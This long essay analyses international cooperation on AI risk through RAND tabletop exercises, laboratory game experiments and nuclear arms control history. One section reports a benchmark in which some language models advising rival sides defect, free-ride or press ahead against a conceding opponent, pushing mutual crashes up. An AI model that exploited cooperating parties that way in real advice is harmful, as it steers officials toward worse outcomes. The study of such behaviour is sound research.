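The change between the two turns of Robot Insurgency is better evidence than the comparison between scenarios, because the same people took part in both turns. In the first turn, cooperation with China was only one possibility and depended on who had attacked, but by the second, every group considered it vital. However, the danger had changed along with the identity of the attacker. It had become worldwide and much harder to contain, which could have increased support for cooperation by itself.

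Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency differ even more. Two Moonshots presents a spending programme and a company's claim, while Robot Insurgency presents deaths and failing infrastructure, and the participants were also different. A fairer test would give similar groups equally serious crises, one involving a shared accident and the other a rival's lead.

The accident produced wide agreement on forms of cooperation that required little sacrifice. A back channel would not limit either country's AI development, and locking down networks would be an emergency measure. In Two Moonshots, China's bid for AGI led only some participants to favour an understanding that could require the United States to give up part of its advantage, which is much closer to mutual restraint.

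Viral Uplift shows that an accident can also increase competition. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. An accident that shows how dangerous a technology is may also show how useful it could be as a weapon. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. They also discussed what should count as a threshold for deterrence or escalation, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and states that might misuse them.

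Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that European officials disagreed about how much to tell potential adversaries. The researchers ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the participants' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, appeared with few safeguards.

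Some options limited information about the threat to small groups of trusted allies, while others shared it widely, even with potential adversaries. The common danger led the officials to consider cooperation but did not settle whether to cooperate. Acting against the model's developer was also awkward, because the government would have to admit that it had backed a dangerous product. Such a government might be reluctant to tell a rival what had gone wrong. As in Robot Insurgency, diplomacy was too slow for the crisis, and the officials wanted international arrangements that they could activate quickly.

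### Breakwater and the temptation to strike first

RAND's two-player game Breakwater (2026) is about preventive action, such as attack or sabotage, in the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Mazarr points out that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

A state might strike first even if war would leave it worse off than the present balance, because waiting risks domination by its rival. Suppose a government values the present balance at 10, domination by its rival at 2 and the aftermath of a preventive attack at 5. If the rival has probability p of achieving domination when the government waits, the expected value of waiting is 2p + 10(1 − p). Attacking is better when p exceeds 62.5%.

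Mazarr recommends greater resilience. If this raised the value of losing from 2 to 4, the government would attack only when p exceeded about 83%. He also proposes mutual restraint and assurance, which would lower p as long as the government believed in them.

The example leaves out how the rival might respond. If China saw the United States preparing to attack, it might strike first or hide its AI programme, which would make the United States even more suspicious. A committee of American officials can discuss this spiral but cannot act it out, because nobody in the room decides what China does. Two opposing players in a game can act it out, because each has to respond to the other's decisions.

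### One government, few runs and no consequences

The main limit of the committee format as evidence about cooperation is that it had no Chinese team. The exercises therefore provide some evidence about American willingness to cooperate, but almost none about China's. In Robot Insurgency, Beijing might suspect that the United States had released the agents, or refuse to reveal which Chinese networks were infected. If each government had a 70% chance of being willing to cooperate, and the two decisions were independent, both would be willing only 49% of the time.

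An AI system could play the missing government. In July 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS held *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which members of Congress from both parties played the United States against a custom AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent might be a useful stand-in for Chinese hackers, but it would have learned little from this training about when Chinese leaders would accept a limit or keep a promise.

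The number of runs is also small. Even if the four Robot Insurgency groups were a random sample, the fact that all four wanted a back channel would be consistent with as few as about 40% of similar groups wanting one. The sample was not random, because RAND invited many of the participants for their work on AI or interest in it. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks makes a similar criticism of wargames in general, arguing that organisers run too few of them and cannot control for differences in the players' backgrounds.

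The agreement among the Robot Insurgency groups is more convincing because their makeup varied greatly. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials. The third group had 11 analysts and one official, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts, yet both concluded that cooperation with China would be vital.

The participants also faced no consequences for their recommendations. They could easily recommend a call to Beijing in a two-hour discussion, but a real official might have to defend it to Congress while newspapers blamed China for the deaths in Los Angeles. Recommending military action was just as easy because nobody would die. The War on the Rocks article adds that players are much more inclined to act in games than they would be in reality. That could inflate support for both diplomacy and force, since a committee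 that has met to give advice may be reluctant to recommend waiting.

A session also ends before anyone can make an agreement, so the exercises provide some evidence about how cooperation might start but very little about how long it would last. Girven describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness", and they are better suited to finding out what a government would need in a crisis than to predicting what it would do.

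Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with changes. One possible version would let participants analyse and attribute the attack quickly. RAND could test how strongly uncertainty about the attacker discourages cooperation by running both that version and the original with similar groups.

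## Laboratory experiments with people and with language models as players

In a laboratory experiment, hundreds of people can play the same game for money, which lets researchers measure how often players cooperate under different conditions. Because the players are mostly students with tens of dollars or euros at stake, their behaviour is better evidence about what helps or hurts cooperation than about how often governments would cooperate.

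### The chance of another round

The best-studied game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. In these experiments, two players meet over a computer network, and after each round a random draw, with odds known to both, determines whether they play another. When the match ends, each player starts again with a new partner.

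In early experiments, repetition increased cooperation only modestly. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% in 1978, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. But their players had just one match under each set of odds. Dal Bó and Fréchette used newer data to estimate how often players with the same payoffs would cooperate in the first round as they gained experience.

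| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time, and the odds that the match will continue make little difference to them. With experience, they learn to cheat when it will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably continue. This gives some support to the idea that cooperation starts easily, and suggests that whether it lasts depends on how long the players expect the relationship to continue. Governments have dealt with each other over many weapons but have never been through a race to AGI, so they may resemble beginners more than experts.

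The gain from cheating matters as much as the odds. The next table compares two sets of payoffs, scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. With a small temptation, a player gains an extra 0.09 by cheating a cooperative partner and gets −0.57 by cooperating with a partner who cheats. With a large temptation, these figures are 2.57 and −1.86. The third column assumes that the partner either cooperates until someone cheats or always cheats. It shows how likely the player must think the first type is for cooperation to be worthwhile, calculated with a formula from the survey.

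| Temptation | Chance of another round | Confidence needed | Players who cooperated at the start of the seventh match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 39% | 49% |
| Small | 75% | 16% | 68% |
| Large | 50% | No amount is enough | 15% |
| Large | 75% | 81% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 22% | 30% |
| Large | 95% | 10% | 60% |

In theory, patient players can sustain cooperation under the large temptation once the chance of another round reaches 72%, but most players still cheated when it was 90%. Across all the experiments, 14% of players cooperated at the start of the seventh match when lasting cooperation was impossible in theory, and only 49% did when it was possible. Two states may therefore fail to cooperate even when cooperation is possible in a model.

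Players also carry expectations from one partner to the next. A player whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, usually a different person. When players know which round is the last, cooperation tends to collapse near the end.

Dal Bó and Fréchette helped run the experiments that supplied 73% of the players, but they report that the main results hold in other researchers' data. A bigger problem for applying these results to AI is that a random draw ends each match, whereas a state might end an AI race by winning it.

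### When a hostile move may be an accident

Players in those games saw exactly what their partners had done. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

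In experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues, players cooperated by giving up 2 points so that their partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. When the benefit was 3, always defecting was the only stable strategy, and players cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. At the largest benefit, the researchers also varied how often the computer reversed a player's move. Players cooperated 78% of the time when it reversed none and 82% when it reversed one in 16, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight.

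People responded to errors by becoming more patient. When the benefits made cooperation sustainable, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, versus 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before they retaliated, and some then gave cooperation another chance. This avoids much of the back-and-forth retaliation that a single mistake can cause between two tit-for-tat players. Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones in these sessions. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

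Such patience would be riskier for states if a rival could gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement once. Players in the experiment also knew what the others had done and were unsure only of why, whereas a government may not even know whether its rival's new data centre breaks an agreement.

Cooperation is less durable when players have to infer each other's moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Embrey and colleagues in which partners saw only whether their joint project had succeeded, which depended partly on luck. Many players cooperated at first, but in far fewer pairs were both partners still cooperating in the last round of a match. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the parties monitored it only through its visible results, because each disappointing result would look like possible cheating.

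### Averting a disaster when nobody knows where it begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, added a shared disaster to the prisoner's dilemma. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

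A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine bought their shares, a student who bought none would save €6 but lose €15.75. The threat of disaster had therefore changed the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which nobody gains by cheating as long as the others contribute.

In other sessions, a computerised wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both. Students knew these ranges when they chose, but the wheel spun only afterwards.

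| | Both known | Only the loss uncertain | Only the threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that averted disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average chips pledged per group | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average chips bought per group | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Students who bought fewer than they pledged | 2% | 2% | 82% | 75% |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggered it made cooperation collapse. The payoffs explain why. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip also paid each of them €0.05, so a student who spent €1 on it got back only €0.20, while the ten students together got back €2. The group would therefore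 have done best by buying all 200 chips, but each member did better by leaving the €1 chips to others.

The pledges give reason to be cautious about diplomatic declarations. Groups that faced an uncertain threshold promised slightly more than the others and delivered about half as much. When the threshold was known, students kept their word because they had little reason to break it. Even then, two groups failed, and in each of them a single member bought far less than promised.

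In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the dividing line would be a range of about 16 chips. If the threshold lay somewhere between 142 and 158, each expensive chip would reduce a student's own expected loss by almost its full price, and buying enough to be safe would be worthwhile. A modest improvement in knowledge could therefore have a large effect, but only if it brought a group's uncertainty below the dividing line.

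*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes earlier experiments and concludes that players cooperate more when they face even an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers could lose control of it, or how much compute it would take to build such a system. Governments do not even have a reliable range for this danger point, as the students in the experiments did. If the experiments are a guide, research into where the danger begins would help cooperation more than further evidence of how bad a disaster would be. Negotiators could agree on a limit, such as a cap on training compute, but a state that slightly exceeded it would not expect immediate disaster, so inspection and penalties would have to deter violations instead.

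The comparison has limits. The AI problem is harder because a state that refused to restrain its AI development might gain power over the others, whereas a student who bought no chips only saved a few euros. But the students made one simultaneous choice, while governments can restrain themselves gradually and watch how their rivals respond.

### When power is about to shift

A longer future helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can hinder cooperation when one side is becoming stronger. In Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), paid players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They reached wasteful outcomes more often when another round was more likely.

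In an invented example, two states share a resource worth 10 in each round. The first state has a 70% chance of winning a conflict now, but only a 30% chance from the next round on. A conflict permanently destroys a fifth of the resource and gives the winner the rest, so fighting now is worth 5.6 per round to the first state (70% of the remaining 8). If it waits, it can get at most 10 in the current round. After that, its stronger rival needs to offer it only 2.4 per round, which is what it could then expect from fighting.

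If the chance of another round is 50%, waiting is worth up to 12.4 in total and fighting 11.2, so the two states can reach a deal. At 75%, fighting is worth more than waiting, 22.4 compared with at most 17.2. The rising state would promise to stay generous, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

This complicates the advice to make rivals care more about the future. A state that expected to fall behind in AI would have more to lose from waiting the longer it expected to stay behind. Patience, which supports agreements when states' relative power is steady, could therefore hasten conflict when it is changing.

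### Language models in games about AI risks

There appears to be no published experiment of similar quality in which people play an AI race. Such an experiment would have to let players end the game by winning, expose everyone to a disaster if they rushed, and vary inspection or the size of the prize between similar groups. Without one, evidence about human players must come from simpler games or role-playing exercises.

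Researchers have, however, put language models into games about AI risks. The largest such test covered here is GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues, which has 1,535 scenarios in its revised version, down from 2,009. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn risks from a repository compiled at MIT into six types of two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister and a rival must each choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment, while Claude 4.5 Opus recommended limits.

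The same model usually advised both sides, without communication between them. A pair of choices counted as a success if it gave the two sides the highest combined payoff. The 15 models succeeded 61% of the time on average, but their success rates varied widely.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
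| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaves roughly as self-interest would suggest, cooperating far more often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, so something other than the payoffs must be influencing their choices.

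The models' choices depend partly on how the game is presented. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numerical payoffs to the stories, the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In games where the two sides only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options cut success by 10.5 points.

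Changing the rules of the game helped, but promises of restraint could also invite exploitation. In tests with six models, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the success rate by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, where each side would rather the other gave way, contracts and non-binding messages often backfired because a model that learned the other side would give way tended to press ahead. Mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

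Other tests also give little reason to expect more capable models to cooperate more. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success rate. They also cite work by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length before answering became free-riders, leaving others to contribute to a shared benefit.

### What a model's choice can tell us about governments

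A language model's choice is weak evidence about what a government would do, because the model has no territory, voters or army to lose. These games also last only one round. Most importantly, the gap between 98% and 2% cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemmas must come from differences between the models, since the incentives were identical. A researcher who used one model to play both China and the United States could find almost constant cooperation or almost none, depending on the model.

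The results matter more directly if officials take advice from models, which is a realistic prospect. Cobben and colleagues cite a 2025 report that the commander of the US Eighth Army was looking to generative AI to inform how he leads. Because the benchmark tests models as advisers, it is more relevant to this question than to predicting governments' own choices. If one aide described a negotiation as a story and another described it as a table of payoffs, they might get opposite recommendations. An official could check for this by asking the question in several ways and consulting more than one model.

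Rival governments would probably also use different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the success rate fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the losses. A government advised by a cooperative model could therefore do badly against one advised by a less cooperative model. Officials who knew this might choose a less cooperative model to protect themselves, even if both countries would be better off with cooperative ones.

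## Nuclear arms control from 1946 to the expiry of New START

Rival governments with nuclear weapons faced choices like those in the laboratory games, but with their countries' survival at stake. From 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to a series of limits. The last binding limit on their long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

### The Baruch Plan and who had to go first

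In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a United Nations commission with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, including uranium supplies and the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. Cheating would be easier to spot, because any plant making bomb material outside the authority's control would be a clear violation.

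Baruch already worried about breakout. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted members to agree on punishments in advance and give up the right to veto them in the UN Security Council. An earlier American report had avoided discussing enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

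Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons. The two sides wanted many of the same steps in the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first | International control of uranium and atomic plants, with punishments that no state can veto | A ban on atomic weapons, including the American ones |
| Comes later | The United States gives up its bombs | International control, with the veto intact |
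| Who is exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union, which opens its industry while its rival still has bombs | The United States, which gives up its bombs before anyone can check for secret Soviet ones |

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the American plan called for the United States to eliminate its whole stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Baruch proposed moving in stages, which limited what the United States risked at each step. This helped the Soviet Union less, because Moscow could not take back what inspectors had learned about its mines and factories if Washington later backed out. Moscow also argued that no negotiation could be fair while Washington could use its nuclear monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

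The Soviet government was willing to accept some inspection. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto then kept the plan from going further.

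A different sequence of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. If that expectation drove Stalin, the two countries were in something like a stag hunt without trust, and a believable American offer might have changed his mind. If he wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, the situation was a prisoner's dilemma and no sequence of steps would have helped. Gromyko's recollection is compatible with either motive.

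### 1963: a ban on the tests that outsiders could detect

The superpowers did not agree on any limit to their own nuclear programmes for another 17 years. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which brought them close to nuclear war, seems to have led them to agree. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a retired diplomat who remembered the crisis as the moment when serious negotiations began.

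During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. This first step was the easiest because neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Both kept the link for the rest of the Cold War.

A ban on nuclear tests was harder, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and they could use the visit to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each government had made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could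 accept.

Calculation could not settle the matter. Suppose sensors leave 20 unexplained tremors a year, one of which is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance, both below the 50% needed for deterrence in the earlier monitoring example. But if a country needs three tests that year to gain anything, and all three are among the 20 tremors, the chance of catching at least one is 40% with three visits and 75% with seven. The gap between the two offers could therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on how many tests a cheating country would need.

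The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance by picking up sound waves or radioactive particles. This made the treaty easy to verify but limited what it achieved, because both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

The same dispute has returned. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban underground tests and allow on-site inspections, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. In a February 2026 speech, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", or muffling the shock that seismometers pick up (*Note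 verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno, 2026). China denies the accusation (*US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, Africanews, 2026).

Opponents of a complete ban cited decoupling in the original debate too. A large enough underground cavity can weaken the seismic signal, but as Daley explains, its usefulness to a cheat depends on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could pick the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Because the 1996 treaty is still not in force, nobody has a right to inspect the Chinese site.

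### 1972: limits that satellites could check

In 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against such missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack first and hope to stop whatever its damaged enemy fired back. By limiting its defences, each side stayed vulnerable and so reassured the other that it was not planning such an attack.

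Both agreements relied on satellites, and presumably spies, instead of inspectors. Missile silos are large and stay in one place, so each country could count them without the other's help. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern across the Cold War. Monitoring this way avoided the transparency-security trade-off, since neither side revealed more than the other could already see.

The agreement was again limited, because satellite images could show how many silos a country had but not how many warheads were inside each missile. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the limits.

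Rough equality also helped, because the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles since the 1960s and neither side was clearly behind when it signed. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a close contest makes cheating harder to prevent, because a short dash puts the follower ahead. But with more than a thousand nuclear missiles on each side, fifty hidden ones would not have saved the cheat from retaliation. T in the payoff table was therefore only slightly higher than C. With C = 3 and R = 1, deterring cheating requires a 50% chance of detection if T is 5, but only 9% if T is 3.2.

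The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second SALT treaty in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it because relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986. Enemies can evidently restrain themselves for some years without a binding treaty.

### 1987 and 1991: inspectors on site

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the superpowers' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut their long-range weapons. Each country now had to declare the number, types and locations of its weapons limited by the treaties. The other checked the declarations by satellite and by sending inspectors, who mostly took simple measurements. Each side also tracked the other's missile tests by radar.

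A change of Soviet leader probably made these inspections possible. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had treated as espionage. Wan, Tefera and colleagues argue in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that independent verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. Trust may explain the timing of the inspections, but the treaties of 1963 and 1972 were reached with very little trust because neither country had to admit the other's inspectors.

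Baker notes that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to the more important long-range ones. This supports the idea of building cooperation step by step, though it doesn't prove that the early steps caused the later ones. The same improvement in relations could have produced the treaties on both kinds of missile.

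These systems worked well once they existed. According to Baker, the INF, START and New START systems had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile. A perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record, but decades have passed since some of these events, which has given evidence of what inspectors missed time to emerge from defectors and archives.

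### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq and North Korea

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, deals mainly with countries that have no nuclear weapons. They promise never to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race.

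Physics makes the inspectors' task easier, because the hardest part of building a bomb is obtaining suitable uranium or plutonium, and both are rare and radioactive. For decades, however, inspectors concentrated on the facilities that governments had declared. Iraq, an NPT member that accepted inspections, took advantage of this and came close to building a bomb through a secret programme that became known only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

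The failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to a stronger inspection system. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, governments declare more of their nuclear-related sites, and inspectors can investigate suspicious places much more easily. Baker found no known major failure in countries that have accepted both the protocols and the older safeguards. Even the older system's failures had limited consequences, because the secret programmes it missed all ended before they produced a weapon.

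Enforcement of the NPT failed in North Korea. The country joined the treaty in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

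The other powers had years of warning about North Korea's nuclear programme, but an attack risked a devastating war on the Korean peninsula, and sanctions did not stop the programme. The powers no longer agree on the aim. DiNanno complains that Russia, which once joined the other recognised nuclear powers in opposing the programme, has become North Korea's ally and calls the programme a "closed issue". A threat to punish violations may therefore weaken long after a violation, as the countries that made the threat fall out.

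### How the treaties between Washington and Moscow ended

The ABM Treaty stayed in force despite a clear case of Soviet cheating. In the 1980s, American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. After years of denials, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush had given the required six months' notice, arguing that the country needed defences against missiles from hostile states outside the treaty, such as North Korea. Better technology had also made such defences look more practical. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the damage was limited because weeks earlier the two countries'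 presidents had signed another treaty to reduce the number of deployed warheads.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after a dispute over cheating. Since 2014, the United States had publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the rules and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute. DiNanno says the United States withdrew because Russian violations had put it at an "intolerable disadvantage". China had never joined and was free to build the same kinds of missile, which made the treaty less attractive to American planners whether or not Russia complied.

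New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. It came apart in stages, as described in Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) and *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026):

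- In 2020 the two countries stopped inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They never resumed them.
- In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed.
- In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its NATO allies sought its defeat in Ukraine.
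- In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied.
- On 5 February 2026 the treaty expired.

After the suspension, both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). If so, they kept to the limits for more than five years after inspections stopped. But Russia had also halted the treaty's data exchanges in 2023, so each side knew less and less about whether the other was complying.

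DiNanno's main argument for letting the treaty lapse was that it did not cover China's growing arsenal, Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, or new Russian systems such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He also accused Russia of ignoring political promises to cut shorter-range weapons, which leaders in Washington and Moscow had made in the early 1990s. Those promises were not legally binding.

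China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. In DiNanno's account, China took advantage of the restraint that New START imposed on the United States and Russia. Deals between two powers are generally vulnerable to a third power's buildup. If two rivals each keep 1,550 warheads, a third with 200 hardly affects the balance. But if the third has 1,000, each of the first two may feel, even without any complaint against the other, that it needs enough warheads for both opponents at once, which an equal limit doesn't allow.

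### What has replaced New START

No treaty has replaced New START. In December 2026, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* reported that the United States was not negotiating new limits with either Russia or China.

Some restraint may continue without a treaty, as it did after 1979. Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. But an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no agreement to do so, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, warned that if the United States added warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster. Each country therefore has some reason not to exceed the limits first. But neither has a right to inspect the other, so a false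 alarm could end this restraint even if both were still within the limits.

Less demanding cooperation has lasted better. The United States and Russia still carry out several measures from the Cold War, such as warning each other before certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Both countries also run risk-reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Moscow that the American military alert was not aimed at Russia. On the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021.

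In November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

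Dialogue between these countries has been easy to interrupt, often because of disputes over other issues. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China held talks with the United States in November 2023 but did not continue them because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

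The powers also disagree, as they did in 1946, about who should go first. China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it accepts any limits, while Washington wants a new agreement to cover China's arsenal. After the summit, Trump said it is hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's demand for prior cuts in his published remarks at Shenzhen, which may or may not signal a change.

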